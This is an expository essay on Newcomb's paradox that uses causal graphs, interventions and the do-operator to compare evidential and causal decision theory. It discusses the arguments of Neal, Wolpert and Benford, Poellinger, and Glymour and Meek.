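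In the running example, ε_C acts like a fair coin that determines the agent's predisposition. With probability 0.95, ε_A makes the agent act in character, and otherwise the agent does the opposite. With the same probability, ε_P makes the predictor read the predisposition correctly. The three error terms determine everything else, so Sjölander defines an agent as one setting of the error terms, which gives eight kinds of agent here.

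About 2.4% of agents are predisposed to one-boxing, are read correctly by the predictor, and then act out of character by taking both boxes. Such an agent finds the million and leaves with $1,001,000. To find out what the same agent would have received for taking one box, we replace the equation for A with A := one and keep the error terms. The forecast stays the same, so the agent would have received $1,000,000. Repeating this for the other seven kinds of agent shows that every agent would get $1,000 more from two boxes than from one, whereas the truncated factorisation gave us only the average difference.

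The error terms must be independent, as the background factors had to be for the Markov condition. Suppose the predictor misreads exactly those agents who will act out of character. The act and the forecast would each still match the predisposition 95% of the time, but the forecast would always match the act. With independent errors, the predictor is right 90.5% of the time. The errors might be related if some agents arrive with a headache that the predictor notices and that later affects their choice. The headache would then have to become part of C, or a separate node with arrows to A and P.

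### Checking the graph against the story

Two pairs of nodes have no arrow between them, A with P and C with U, so there are two independences to check.

The act and the prediction should be independent given C. Among agents predisposed to one-boxing, 95% should take one box whether the predictor forecast one box or two. Suppose the observed rates were instead 97% for those forecast to take one box and 57% for those forecast to take two. The overall rate would still be 95%, but the predictor would be detecting something that C leaves out, perhaps how strong the predisposition is. As with the thermometers in a "hot" room, we can fix this by giving C more values.

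Given the act and the prediction, C should be independent of the payoff, because the agent cares only about money and the two boxes are the only source of it. If the predictor also paid a bonus to people with a trusting character, this independence would fail, and we would need an arrow C → U.

*What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* (2009) denies that the story determines a single graph. It describes two players, Fearful and Realist, who interpret the story as different games with different causal relations between choice and prediction. In Realist's game, the choice and the prediction are causally independent, and a player with free will in Realist's sense can change how accurate the predictor is. Neal responds to Wolpert and Benford's 2011 version of this argument. As he understands them, one interpretation fixes the predictor's accuracy and the other makes the choice and the prediction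 probabilistically independent. He rejects the second because it removes the predictor's skill, which Newcomb's problem requires. The common-cause graph supports him, since in it the choice and the prediction are correlated although neither affects the other.

### Prediction from statistical traits

What C represents depends on how the predictor works. In the least exotic method Neal describes, the predictor sorts people into categories and records how often people in each category take one box.

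In one of his examples, 80% of people belong to a category in which only 5% take one box, and the other 20% belong to a category in which 55% do. Out of 100 people, that makes 4 one-boxers in the large category and 11 in the small one. A predictor who forecasts the more common choice in each category will correctly predict 11 of the 15 one-boxers (73%) and 76 of the 85 two-boxers (89%). Newcomb's problem requires the same accuracy for both. The predictor can equalize them at 77% by also forecasting one-boxing for a random 14% of the large category.

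Collecting the data would take some deception, because people may not do what they say they would do in a hypothetical case. The predictor would have to convince early participants that it already had a good record, watch what they did, and adjust the accuracy it claimed until it matched the accuracy it achieved.

Neal discusses an experiment by the psychologists Shafir and Tversky (1992) that came close to this. They told 40 people that a computer program had predicted their choices from their earlier answers in the session, and 65% took one box. The program did not exist, but Shafir and Tversky found afterwards that a simple rule based on those earlier answers would have correctly identified 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. Neal thinks this is probably an overestimate, because they chose the rule using the same 40 people, but any accuracy above 50.05% is enough for EDT and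 CDT to give different answers.

A trait can help predict a choice without causing it. In one of Neal's examples, the trait is being less than 180 cm tall. Participants below that height are more likely to be female, and sex might affect the choice. Standing an agent on a hidden box during the examination could change the prediction but not the agent's decision, so the graph has no arrow from height to A. The graph is Sex → Height → P and Sex → A, with sex as the common cause even if the predictor measures only height.

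The agent also must not know too much about C. Neal criticises a story by Viger and colleagues in which a predictor asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. She is one, and knows that nearly all such students take both boxes. Before she chooses, she can work out that the opaque box is empty, so her choice gives her no further evidence. Knowing C blocks the path A ← C → P.

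To avoid this, the predictor can use traits that people don't know they have, such as brain volume or a gene variant, or categories of people whose habits nobody knows. Even then, an agent may have reason to doubt that the overall accuracy applies to them. Suppose the predictor is right 70% of the time overall, and an agent knows they belong to the smaller of two categories, which contains a fifth of the population, but doesn't know how people in either category choose. Neal calculates that this agent should give the predictor only a 63% chance of being right about them.

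### One forecast for everyone

In Neal's "impersonal" version, the predictor does not examine the agent at all. It estimates what proportion of some population would take one box, and fills everyone's opaque box if this is more than half. Suppose the agent knows that the proportion is either 80% or 20%, considers these equally likely, and regards themselves as typical. If they take one box, the probability that one-boxers are the majority becomes

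(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

The probability that the opaque box contains $1,000,000 is 0.8 if the agent takes one box and 0.2 if they take both. Conditioning on the choice gives one-boxing an expected payoff of $800,000 and two-boxing $201,000. Intervening on the choice leaves the probability at 0.5, so the payoffs are the same as in the running example and two-boxing yields $1,000 more.

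The common cause is whatever inclines people in this population towards one choice. Neal suggests that for the adults of Toronto it might be the climate, genes shared among old families, or a book that many people bought in the same shop. These influences affect the agent, and they also affected the forecast through the people the predictor sampled.

One-boxers often ask two-boxers, "Why ain'cha rich?", because in the usual problem most one-boxers leave with a million dollars and most two-boxers don't. But in the impersonal version, either everyone's opaque box is full or everyone's is empty, so every two-boxer leaves with $1,000 more than every one-boxer in the same population.

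### Neal's argument for two boxes

Neal starts with the smoking lesion, where nearly everyone agrees that the agent should smoke. He then changes the story so that everyone wants to smoke and knows all the facts, and the lesion instead affects which decision rule people use. He next considers the impersonal version, and finally the standard problem with prediction from traits. In all four cases, the act is correlated with a bad outcome only because the agent is uncertain about a common cause. Neal argues that this is no reason to avoid the act.

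He also asks us to imagine knowing every causal link between the agent's choice and the forecast. He thinks it would then be clear that the agent should take both boxes. Since this would hold whatever the links were, it should also hold when the agent doesn't know them. He suspects that people find this hard to see because a realistic case has so many possible links. In a town of Norwegian and Italian families, for example, the forecast might depend on church membership, library loans or bowling scores.

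An evidentialist can use the graph to resist the argument for taking both boxes. Taking both pays $1,000 more for any fixed value of the common cause C, but EDT weights those values differently for each act, so taking one box can still be better on average. Neal quotes a similar reply from the philosopher Arif Ahmed (2014), who says that before the agent learns about the common cause, the act is a symptom of what is in the box, but afterwards it is not, so it may be rational to choose differently in the two situations.

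Neal's psychological explanation of one-boxing has the same weakness. Shafir and Tversky found that some people cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma when they don't know what the other player chose, but defect once they know, whichever choice it was. They call this "quasi-magical thinking". But someone following EDT might do the same, because their own choice stops being evidence about the other player's choice once they know what the other player chose.

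So the argument is best understood as a challenge to evidentialists who would smoke in the original story but take one box in the standard problem. They must change their minds somewhere between the two, and should be able to explain why. Neal thinks the debate should focus on the lesion that affects decision rules, since it is simpler than either version with boxes.

### Simulating the agent

A predictor that relies on statistical traits will not reach an accuracy of, say, 99.99%, because some people's choices depend on whether they recall a particular memory or their pencil breaks during a calculation. Neal argues that the predictor could foresee such choices only by scanning the agent's brain and body and simulating their deliberation in detail. Quantum physics rules out a perfect copy of a person, and nobody knows whether an imperfect one would be good enough. A program on a digital computer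 would be easy to copy, but Neal treats that as a different problem.

Let S be the choice that the simulated person makes. The arrows are

C → A, C → S, S → P, A → U, P → U,

where C is now the state that the predictor scanned. There is still no arrow from A to P. But Neal assumes functionalism about consciousness, according to which a sufficiently detailed simulation of a person is itself conscious. The simulated person has the same kind of thoughts as the real one and faces what looks like the same pair of boxes. Someone deliberating in front of the boxes therefore can't tell whether their choice is A or S, and setting S does change the forecast.

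Suppose the chooser thinks that they are equally likely to be real or simulated, and in either case wants the real person to have the money. If they are real, taking one box loses $1,000. If they are simulated, taking one box makes the predictor put in the million. The causal advantage of one-boxing is

0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500,

so CDT recommends one box. This result does not depend on the predictor's accuracy, or much on the assumption of equal chances. CDT favours one box as long as the chance of being simulated is greater than 1 in 1,001. EDT agrees, by a margin of $999,000 multiplied by the accuracy.

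*An introduction to Newcomblike problems* mentions the possibility that the agent is in the simulation as one of several ways to see why it should take one box. In an online discussion of Neal's paper, a commenter connected his result to earlier work on CDT in games of imperfect recall, in which a player may face the same choice more than once without remembering it.

If the predictor runs several simulations and goes by the majority, the agent can do slightly better by choosing at random. With three simulations, the best plan is to take one box with a probability of about 0.99983, for an expected gain of eight cents. This works because a single simulation that takes both boxes does not change the majority, and the real person occasionally gets the extra $1,000. Neal uses this example to argue against treating the real and simulated people as one person who must always make the same choice.

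### Objections to the simulation argument

Neal acknowledges that not everyone accepts functionalism. A simulation might reproduce all of a person's behaviour and have no experiences. The agent, who knows that they have experiences, could then conclude that they are real, and Neal thinks they should take both boxes, as they should when the prediction is based on traits. But the simulation would reproduce this reasoning, wrongly conclude that it was real and take both boxes, so the opaque box would be empty. CDT would still recommend taking both boxes, because the real agent's choice would not affect the forecast. CDT's recommendation against such a predictor therefore depends on an unresolved question about consciousness.

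The argument also assumes that the simulated person cares about the real one. The simulation will probably end soon after the choice, and the simulated person will never spend the money. If they care only about themselves, they should choose as if they were real, and CDT again recommends two boxes. Neal finds this indifference bizarre, because the two are nearly identical and neither knows which they are. He doubts it is even coherent, since by the same standard people would have no reason to care about their own future selves. Still, in the usual story the agent doesn't have to care about anyone else's winnings.

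If the agent might be a simulation, it is also doubtful whether this is still Newcomb's problem. The agent is supposed to know that the predictor has already filled the boxes, and such an agent does not know this. Neal accepts that one could exclude the case for this reason, but would then conclude that Newcomb's problem with a nearly perfect predictor is impossible.

That conclusion requires simulation to be the only way to predict very accurately. A predictor could also do very well by admitting to the game only people who have defended one choice in print for years. But these people would know what the predictor had read and could guess the forecast before choosing, like the philosophy student. A simulation that predicts very accurately but is too crude to be conscious is a harder case for Neal, and he leaves it open. The chooser would then know that they were real, and CDT would recommend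 two boxes even though the predictor was almost never wrong.

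## Mistakes in graphs drawn informally

Decision theorists have drawn causal diagrams more often in recent years, but Sjölander complains that they tend to treat the diagrams as heuristic devices rather than mathematical objects. He thinks this leaves it unclear how rigorous their conclusions are and how widely they apply. He also suspects that the debate has gone on so long partly because the models are vague, since authors claim that one theory does better than another in Newcomb's problem without defining "better".

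In the running example, adding one arrow to the graph or merging two of its nodes can turn a $1,000 advantage for taking two boxes into an $809,000 advantage for taking one.

### Leaving out the common cause

The simplest graph, A → U ← P, omits the predisposition C, so it implies that the act and the forecast are independent. If they were, the predictor in the running example would forecast one box for 50% of one-boxers and 50% of two-boxers, instead of 90.5% and 9.5%.

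The omission mainly distorts EDT. This graph has no open path through which the act could be evidence about the forecast, so conditioning on the act gives $500,000 for one box and $501,000 for two. This is the only reason EDT seems to agree with CDT and the problem seems to disappear.

We can defend the three-node graph as the result of surgery on the full one. If we set the act in the four-node graph, we delete the arrow C → A. C then influences only the forecast, so we can average over its values and drop it, which leaves A → U ← P with Pr(P = one) = 0.5. This graph correctly describes the situation after an intervention, and it gives the same answers as the truncated factorisation. An agent who follows CDT can therefore accept the whole four-node graph, including the 90.5%, and still calculate that two boxes are worth $1,000 more. Some forum writers are thus wrong to say that CDT ignores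 the predictor's record because its graph leaves the record out.

Someone who reads the graph this way must return to the full one to answer other questions. Suppose an agent has taken both boxes without outside intervention, and a bystander offers a ticket that pays $100 if the opaque box is full. In the three-node graph, the ticket is worth $50. In the four-node graph, a two-boxer has a 9.5% chance of a full box, so the ticket is worth $9.50, and an agent who paid $40 for it would lose about $30 on average.

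### Drawing a correlation as a causal arrow

Adding an arrow A → P restores the correlation. The distribution then factorises as

Pr(A, P, U) = Pr(A) × Pr(P | A) × Pr(U | A, P),

and this product gives the right probability for every combination of act, forecast and payoff. EDT can use the graph as it stands.

If we set the act, the truncated factorisation deletes Pr(A) but keeps Pr(P | A = a), as if that factor described how the forecast responds to the act. The results are the same as those we got earlier by conditioning, $905,000 for one box and $96,000 for two, because A has no parents in this graph and the intervention therefore has no arrow to cut. CDT then seems to recommend one box, but this follows from the drawing alone, without any argument about what it is rational to do.

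Assigning acts by coin toss after the predictor has finished is a good test of the arrow A → P. If the arrow were causal, a forecast the predictor sealed yesterday would match the act assigned by today's toss 90.5% of the time.

As MacDermott and colleagues explain, EDT's calculation requires only a probability distribution, which one could estimate by watching similar agents play. CDT's also requires the results of experiments in which someone assigns agents their acts. A graph may therefore be adequate for EDT but give the wrong answer for CDT.

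An arrow from act to prediction is sometimes deliberate. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn draws one based on his account of how a decision comes about, not just on the correlation.

### Asking the data to choose the graph

Records of past games may not show which arrows between the act and the forecast are right. Three graphs that all contain A → U ← P can connect the act A to the forecast P by A → P, by P → A, or by a common cause, A ← C → P. With suitable numbers, all three reproduce the distribution of A, P and U exactly, so if nobody has recorded C, they fit the records equally well however many games there are.

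They differ about what would happen if someone intervened:

| Link between act and forecast | Expected payoff under do(A = one) | Expected payoff under do(A = two) | Probability of one-boxing under do(P = one) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A → P | $905,000 | $96,000 | 0.5 |
| P → A | $500,000 | $501,000 | 0.905 |
| A ← C → P | $500,000 | $501,000 | 0.5 |

The graph with P → A gives the right payoffs for both acts, so someone who only wanted CDT's recommendation could use it without noticing anything wrong. But if an assistant secretly changed some forecasts to "one box", the graph wrongly implies that 90.5% of the affected agents would take one box, even though none of them can see the forecasts.

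We reject A → P and P → A for reasons that come from the story, not from the records.

Records of a further variable can help, even if nobody ever sets the act or the forecast. Suppose that, after the forecast, a random half of the agents find a pamphlet in the deliberation room arguing for two boxes, and 80% of those who find it take both. If the arrow A → P were causal, the predictor would have forecast two boxes for

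0.8 × 0.905 + 0.2 × 0.095 = 0.743

of them. In the other two graphs, the figure stays at 50%, since the pamphlet arrived too late to affect the forecast. To distinguish those two graphs from each other, we would need something random that affects only the forecast, such as clerical errors, and we would check whether the agents' choices followed the errors.

### One node for the whole agent

Another shortcut is to give the agent a single node, labelled "me", with arrows to the prediction and the payoff. The label could mean the agent's predisposition when the predictor examined them, the decision they reach in front of the boxes, or the act of taking the boxes. The arrow to the prediction is correct if the node means the predisposition, but not if it means the act.

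In the four-node graph we can calculate what happens if someone sets the predisposition, for example by training the agent before the examination. Both the forecast and the act then match the training with probability 0.95:

E[U | do(C = one)] = 0.95 × $1,000,000 + 0.05 × $1,000 = $950,050

E[U | do(C = two)] = 0.05 × $1,000,000 + 0.95 × $1,000 = $50,950.

Setting only the act gives an expected $500,000 for taking one box and $501,000 for taking two. If the graph has a single node for the agent, "setting me" at the predictor's observed accuracy of 90.5% gives $905,000 and $96,000. Those figures are not the effect of setting either the act or the agent's earlier disposition. An agent who uses this graph is deciding what to do now, but relies on an arrow to the prediction that holds only for what they were like before the examination.

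Sjölander draws separate nodes for the agent's decision theory, beliefs and act. He draws an arrow from the decision theory to the prediction, because the predictor may notice things the decision theory affects, such as eye movements, body language or neural activity. He draws no arrow from the act to the prediction. A graph with one node for the agent can't show both that the decision theory affects the prediction and that the act doesn't.

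Separate nodes also remove what Sjölander calls a "touch of circularity" in EDT. Under EDT, agents should choose the act with the highest E[U | A = a], but that expectation depends on how agents choose, so the act seems to help determine itself. He answers that the agent's estimate of the expectation exists before the act and causes it. Once everyone has acted, the actual averages may agree with the estimate. The causal order runs from beliefs to acts to averages, and a single node for the agent would hide this order.

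### Perfect prediction

If we raise both matching probabilities in the running example to 1, the predictor never errs. Conditioning then gives $1,000,000 for one box and $1,000 for two. Intervening still gives $500,000 and $501,000, since half of all agents are predisposed to each choice. But half of the agents we set to take one box find the opaque box empty, and half of those we set to take two find it full, neither of which ever happens in the story.

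Some forum writers argue that the graph needs an arrow from the act to the prediction. If the prediction always matches the act, they reason, it must still match when an intervention sets the act. On this view, CDT recommends taking one box once the graph is corrected.

One mistake is to treat a predictor's perfect record as a guarantee that its prediction would still match the act under an intervention. Two televisions tuned to the same channel show the same picture because they receive the same signal. If someone unplugs the aerial from one and plays a film on it, the pictures differ, even if they had always matched before. Intervening to set the act similarly cuts it off from the predisposition that the predictor examined, so the act can differ from the prediction.

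A perfect correlation between the act and the prediction is symmetrical, so it is no more evidence that the act causes the prediction than that the prediction causes the act.

The forum writers' conclusion also changes abruptly when the predictor becomes perfect. Surgery produces extra mismatches whatever the predictor's accuracy. They rise to 50% of games from 9.5% in the running example, and from almost none with a predictor who errs once in a million games. But in the second case mismatches are rare rather than impossible, so the argument no longer applies and the common-cause graph is acceptable. It is hard to believe that removing the last error in a million would reverse the direction of influence.

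The forum writers could instead use "perfect" in a stronger sense, meaning that the forecast would be right even if a coin toss the predictor couldn't foresee chose the act after the predictor had finished. Setting the act would then change the forecast, so the ordinary test would give a causal arrow A → P, and CDT would recommend one box by $999,000. But this adds backward causation to the story, which Neal notes Nozick explicitly excluded. Neal also cites McKay (2004), who wondered whether a perfect record might give the agent reason to believe in backward causation, but decided that this raised too many new problems and turned to the possibility of cheating.

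The link between perfect prediction and time travel interested Newcomb too. According to *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, at about the time he devised the problem he was working on whether faster-than-light particles would allow paradoxical messages to the past. But he did not insist that the predictor be perfect. He said he would take one box because he saw no reason to "fight a God-like being".

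If the predictor foresees everything, including the coin toss, then the toss is not an outside intervention. In his 2012 dissertation, the philosopher Roland Poellinger argues that if a model covers an entire deterministic world, nothing is left outside it to intervene, so we can't apply the usual test for an arrow's direction. He cites J. L. Mackie's similar conclusion that under total determinism every event is equally fixed with every other and no causal direction stands out. This would be a reason to doubt that do(A) means anything in such a world, but not a reason to draw A → P.

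The common-cause graph is compatible with perfect prediction. The seemingly impossible mismatches between choice and prediction may still count against CDT, if they suggest that graph surgery is the wrong way to model an agent's own choice. That is an objection to using the do-operator for choices, and moving the arrow does not answer it.

### Do the two arguments describe different games?

David Wolpert and Gregory Benford blame the whole dispute on a failure to specify one joint distribution for the act and the prediction. In *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, they use a version of game theory in which players choose probability distributions instead of single acts. Their one-boxer, Fearful, starts from

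Pr(A, P) = Pr(A) × Pr(P | A).

The agent chooses Pr(A), and the predictor's method fixes Pr(P | A). At the accuracy used in the running example, Fearful does best by taking one box for certain, which is worth $905,000.

Realist, their two-boxer, starts from

Pr(A, P) = Pr(P) × Pr(A | P).

Here the predictor chooses Pr(P) and the agent chooses Pr(A | P). Since the agent doesn't know the forecast, Pr(A | P) has to be the same for both forecasts. Taking both boxes is then better whatever Pr(P) is, and its expected payoff is $501,000 if half of all forecasts are for one box.

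We can't combine the two games. Suppose Realist tosses two coins and takes one box only if both land heads. The choice is independent of the forecast, so the predictor must forecast one box equally often when Realist takes one box and when Realist takes both. Fearful's predictor must forecast one box 90.5% of the time when the player takes one box and 9.5% of the time when the player takes both. No joint distribution satisfies both requirements. The same conflict arises at any accuracy above 50%, which is why Wolpert and Benford call perfect prediction a red herring. It disappears only if the agent is certain to make one choice, because there are then no games with the other choice to compare. An agent certain to take one box earns more than an agent certain to take both.

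Wolpert and Benford conclude that we must decide which game is being played, and that each game has an obvious best choice. They consider it an advantage that their solution uses only standard probability and expected utility, without any theory of free will or causation.

Neal objects that Realist's game discards the predictor's skill, and he also denies that two-boxers have to assume such a game. The forecast can depend probabilistically on the act without depending on it causally. He quotes David Lewis, who insisted in 1981 that CDT should weight the ways outcomes might depend on acts by their unconditional probabilities, not by their probabilities given the act.

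The four-node graph shows what Neal means. It implies both

Pr(P = one | A = one) = 0.905 and Pr(P = one | do(A = one)) = 0.5.

A two-boxer's argument needs only the equation with the do-operator. Wolpert and Benford have no such operator, so they write the two-boxer's assumption as Pr(P = one | A = one) = 0.5, which contradicts the predictor's record. They correctly prove that two distributions are incompatible, but these are the distributions before and after surgery on a single graph. Fearful and Realist could agree on every fact about the game and still disagree about which distribution to use.

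Doing without causation creates another difficulty. Wolpert and Benford claim that the paradox and its solution would be unchanged if the algorithm made its "prediction" after the choice. The order doesn't affect a factorisation, but it can matter a great deal to the agent, because a predictor who works afterwards might have watched the agent choose. The arrow A → P would then be causal, and CDT would recommend one box. Fearful's game is therefore the graph with the misread arrow, since Wolpert and Benford acknowledge that, in causal terms, Fearful's act influences the prediction, and that this would require the agent to move first, contrary to the story.

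They are right, however, that an informal version of the story can leave the distribution unspecified. Neal mentions Isaac Levi, who in 1975 took "highly accurate" to mean only that most forecasts are correct. If most people take both boxes, a predictor who forecasts two boxes for everyone meets that condition, and EDT then recommends taking both boxes. On Levi's reading, we can't tell what EDT recommends unless the story gives the predictor's accuracy for each choice separately.

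### Edges that are openly not causal

Researchers in causal inference use a double-headed arrow, A ↔ P, to mark a correlation without claiming that either variable influences the other. The arrow is shorthand for one or more common causes that they have not drawn. Leaving it out is a claim that A and P have no hidden common cause.

The edge A ↔ P abbreviates A ← H → P, where H is the hidden cause, so we treat it that way when tracing paths. When we set A, we cut every arrow that points into A, including A ↔ P. The graph then gives the same results as the four-node graph in both calculations.

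A plain line, A — P, has its own rules and implies different independences from a double-headed arrow. In chain graphs, it can represent two variables that influence each other until they reach an equilibrium. Suppose we know that an agent took one box and then learn that they were acting out of character. In the running example, the chance of a full box falls from 90.5% to 5%, because such an agent was predisposed to take two. The double-headed arrow allows for this. With a plain line, anything that affects the forecast only through the act becomes irrelevant once we know the act, so the chance would have to stay at 90.5%.

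One forum proposal is to keep CDT but let information about a choice travel along correlation edges as well as causal arrows. In Newcomb's problem, this gives one-boxing a value of $905,000. In the smoking lesion problem with the gene hidden, the same rule lets information travel along the edge Smoking ↔ Cancer, so the agent abstains, as EDT recommends. A rule that preserves every correlation during an intervention is equivalent to EDT. To take one box and also smoke, the agent needs a reason to preserve some correlations and cut others.

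In *Unboxing the Concepts in Newcomb's Paradox*, Poellinger (2013) introduces the epistemic contour, a special kind of edge for correlations that survive intervention. He uses it to reach one-boxing, and he considers the result closer to Nozick's story than Spohn's route to the same answer. His dissertation formally defines a contour as a one-to-one function between the values of two variables, together with its inverse, so knowing either value determines the other. A contour has no direction, and interventions do not cut it.

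Poellinger intends contours for variables that nobody can change separately, for instance because logic, mathematics or the meanings of words connect them. A room's temperature in Celsius and in Fahrenheit would qualify. A critic might say that these are not distinct events and should not have two nodes in a causal graph. Poellinger replies that people rely on knowledge of such non-causal connections when they reason about causes, especially when they move between descriptions of the same thing, and that a graph may as well make it explicit.

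Calculating with contours requires extending the usual rules for graphs. To check for cycles, Poellinger merges all variables joined by contours into one node and requires that the resulting graph have no loops. If the predisposition C influences both A and P, and a contour joins A to P, merging gives C → (A, P) → U, which has no loops. If the agent could see the forecast, the graph would also have an arrow P → A, which merging would turn into a loop. Variables joined by a contour also count as a single node when tracing paths.

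Poellinger's most important rule here is that an intervention cuts every arrow into the whole group of joined variables. Suppose an agent is predisposed to two-boxing and we set A to one. If we cut only C → A, the forecast P would get two incompatible values: "two" from C and "one" from the contour joining it to A. Cutting C → P as well leaves the forecast at "one", and the payoff is $1,000,000. Setting A to two makes the forecast "two" and the payoff $1,000. Poellinger also forbids simultaneous interventions that would give joined variables incompatible values.

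These rules make the calculation consistent, but they don't show that a contour belongs between the act and the forecast. In Newcomb's problem, an assistant can swap the written forecast without changing the agent's act, so the two can be changed separately. A one-to-one function also allows no errors, but the act and the forecast differ in 9.5% of games in the running example.

We could try to allow for prediction errors by joining A to a new variable P*, the forecast that a perfect predictor would have written, and drawing an ordinary causal arrow from P* to the actual forecast P. With an accuracy of 90.5%, setting the act then gives an expected payoff of $905,000 for one-boxing and $96,000 for two-boxing. But Poellinger's principle of equivalence allows an arrow that leaves one of several joined variables to start from any of the others without changing what the graph conveys. We can therefore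 move the start of P* → P to A, which gives A → P, the arrow that the coin toss ruled out.

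## Whether the agent's own choice is an intervention

Contours and similar edges are meant to keep the act correlated with the forecast even when someone sets the act. A simpler way to keep the correlation is to deny that choosing an act counts as setting it in the technical sense. In the graph with the extra node F, EDT conditions on A = one and CDT conditions on F = set to one, so it matters a great deal which of these describes an agent who has just decided.

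### One rule and two events

Glymour and Meek, in *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994), argue that the two camps disagree about nothing else. Their argument has five steps:

1. Everyone should choose the option with the highest expected payoff conditional on choosing it.
2. Taking one box and intervening to take one box are different events, and conditioning on them can give different probabilities.
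3. An intervention on A is a cause of A that has no causes in the graph and affects other nodes only through A. By the Markov condition, it is independent of everything that A does not affect, including the forecast.
4. Evidential decision theorists condition on the act, because they regard a decision as one more effect of the agent's predisposition. Causal decision theorists condition on the intervention, because they think a decision sets the act independently of the predisposition.
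5. So the two camps share a principle of rational choice and disagree about what causes decisions.

The earlier calculation with F illustrates the second and third steps. In *Intervening is Conditioning*, Huber defends the general thesis that probabilities after an intervention are a kind of conditional probability.

Glymour and Meek do not take a side. They think the right recommendation depends on what the agent believes about the causes in the particular case. Hitchcock (2015), in *Conditioning, intervening, and decision*, takes one lesson of their paper to be that we should understand CDT in terms of interventions.

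The argument appeals to two-boxers who are uncomfortable with the usual defence of their view. Two-boxers normally concede that one-boxers can expect to end up richer, but say the game rewards irrationality. Stern, in *Correlation, Causation, and Choice*, finds this unsatisfying because it seems a truism that we should choose whatever we expect to leave us better off. If Glymour and Meek are right, two-boxers can accept the truism, because someone who *intervenes* to take both boxes can expect $501,000, while someone who intervenes to take one can expect $500,000.

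The fourth step is doubtful as a description of what causal decision theorists believe. David Lewis's argument for taking both boxes requires only that the decision not affect what is in the opaque box, so the decision can have earlier causes. The shared principle also has little content. Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, remarks that the difference between EDT and CDT vanishes if their defenders may justify the probabilities they use in any way they like. Glymour and Meek's proposal gets its content from the claim that a decision either is or is not an intervention, and one can investigate which it is.

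According to *Counterfactual Reasoning and Practical Reasoning in Causal Graphs* (Stern 2016), to regard themselves as intervening, agents must believe that the act has causes that the graph may leave out because these causes affect other nodes only through the act. They must also believe that the intention they form by deliberating is one of these causes.

### Pearl's acts and actions

Pearl thinks agents should always regard their own choices as interventions. In *Actions, Plans, and Direct Effects*, a chapter of his book *Causality*, Pearl (2013) distinguishes between an "act" and an "action". An act is behaviour seen from outside. It results from the agent's beliefs, dispositions and surroundings, so other people can predict it and treat it as evidence about those causes. An action is an option the agent is still considering. Pearl says that an action can neither be predicted nor provide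 evidence during deliberation, and that it becomes an act once the agent carries it out.

On this view, Newcomb's problem arises from treating an action as if it were already an act. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024) borrows an example from Pearl's chapter, in which going to the doctor is evidence of being ill, but staying away makes nobody healthier. Pearl therefore tells agents to maximise E[U | do(A = a)]. According to Stern, Pearl avoids calling this "causal decision theory" because the name might suggest that some non-causal theory could also guide decisions.

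The distinction fits the doctor example well. Most people who wonder whether to skip an appointment already know their symptoms, so their choice tells them nothing more. It fits Newcomb's problem less well, because there someone has predicted the choice in advance and is right 90.5% of the time. The agent also knows that the action they choose will soon be an act, and therefore evidence about the box. Pearl needs a reason for the agent to disregard evidence they can foresee, and the fact that they are still deliberating doesn't obviously give them one.

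### An exception to the predictor's record

Suppose a thousand agents in the running example regard themselves as intervening and take both boxes. Each gives the opaque box a 50% chance of being full, so together they expect about 500 full boxes. If they are like the two-boxers in the record, they will find about 95.

An agent who conditions on an intervention must expect the predictor to do no better than chance in their own case. But the predictor's record covers people who deliberated, felt free and reached a decision, as this agent is doing. Stern grants that the agent has no reason to think they are an exception.

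A randomised trial would yield the figure of 50% if an outsider whom the predictor did not foresee assigned the acts, as MacDermott and colleagues require. The figure therefore describes people whose decision somebody else has overridden. But the agent in Newcomb's problem is the person the predictor examined, and it is a further question whether a person can be an outsider to their own predisposition.

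An agent can break the link with C by letting a coin toss that the predictor did not foresee decide. The predictor will then be right half the time, and the agent can expect $500,500, the average of $500,000 for taking one box and $501,000 for taking two. This is more than the $96,000 that ordinary two-boxers average, but less than the $905,000 that ordinary one-boxers average. Judging by the predictor's record, deliberation that follows from the agent's character does not break the link.

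### Choosing only for the intervening self

Stern offers a reply on behalf of two-boxers who follow Glymour and Meek. They can agree that the agent is probably not intervening, but say that a choice is genuine only if it is causally independent of the other variables in the graph, and that the norms of rational choice apply only to genuine choices. On this view, the agent should set aside the possibility that they are not intervening and choose as their intervening self would want to.

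Suppose the agent thinks there is a 1% chance that they are intervening. According to the reply, they should take both boxes because of that 1%, which is worth $10 to them on average. In the other 99% of cases, people who take both boxes receive far less than those who take one, but on this view nobody in those cases is choosing anything, so there is no choice to criticise.

The drawback is that the theory then gives no advice to most of the people who face the boxes. The better the predictor, the fewer of them count as making a choice. The same problem arises for ordinary decisions, since upbringing, genes and personality influence most of them, and friends and employers can often predict them.

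The philosopher J. L. Mackie accepted a conclusion of this kind in 1977. He held that if the agent's character determines the choice and the psychologist has read that character perfectly, it is idle to ask what it would be reasonable to do. Michael Dummett answered in 1986 that the question isn't idle for the person who has to answer it. Someone wavering between one box and two may despair at the thought that the psychologist already knows the outcome, but the thought neither helps them decide nor excuses them from deciding. The question would be idle if the agent believed that, when the opaque box was empty, their hand would fail them however hard they tried to take only that box, because deciding would then make no difference to which boxes they took.

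Stern agrees with Dummett. He thinks an agent has a decision to make as long as they don't know what they will do but believe they will do whatever they decide. An agent who decides to take one box rules out taking both, which was possible as far as they knew, even if it was never possible in fact. An agent who had already learned a perfect predictor's forecast would have no possibility left to rule out.

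Dummett's account of what it is to face a choice seems right. Even if determinism is true, people can't find out what they will do by waiting for their character to produce an action without their choosing it. The account shows that two-boxers can't dismiss the predictor's record by denying that the agent is choosing. But it doesn't show that the agent should use the evidential calculation, because a two-boxer can accept the account and still say that the agent can't affect the box's contents.

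Stern has since tried to rescue Glymour and Meek's argument by adding requirements for a genuine choice, for instance that the objective chances favour none of the options before the agent decides. He concedes that some readers will find such requirements excessive, perhaps even the original requirement that the choice be an intervention. He thinks that reaction could begin a new argument against taking both boxes, and says he would be content with that result.

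### When nobody can intervene

Stern also describes versions of the story in which the agent should be certain that they are not intervening. In one, the predictor is right in every possible case, not just every actual one. The act then can't have an omitted cause of the kind an intervention requires, because in some possible cases that cause would set the act to one thing while the predisposition led the predictor to forecast another. The agent could have influenced the forecast earlier by changing C, but once in front of the boxes they can't change A independently of C.

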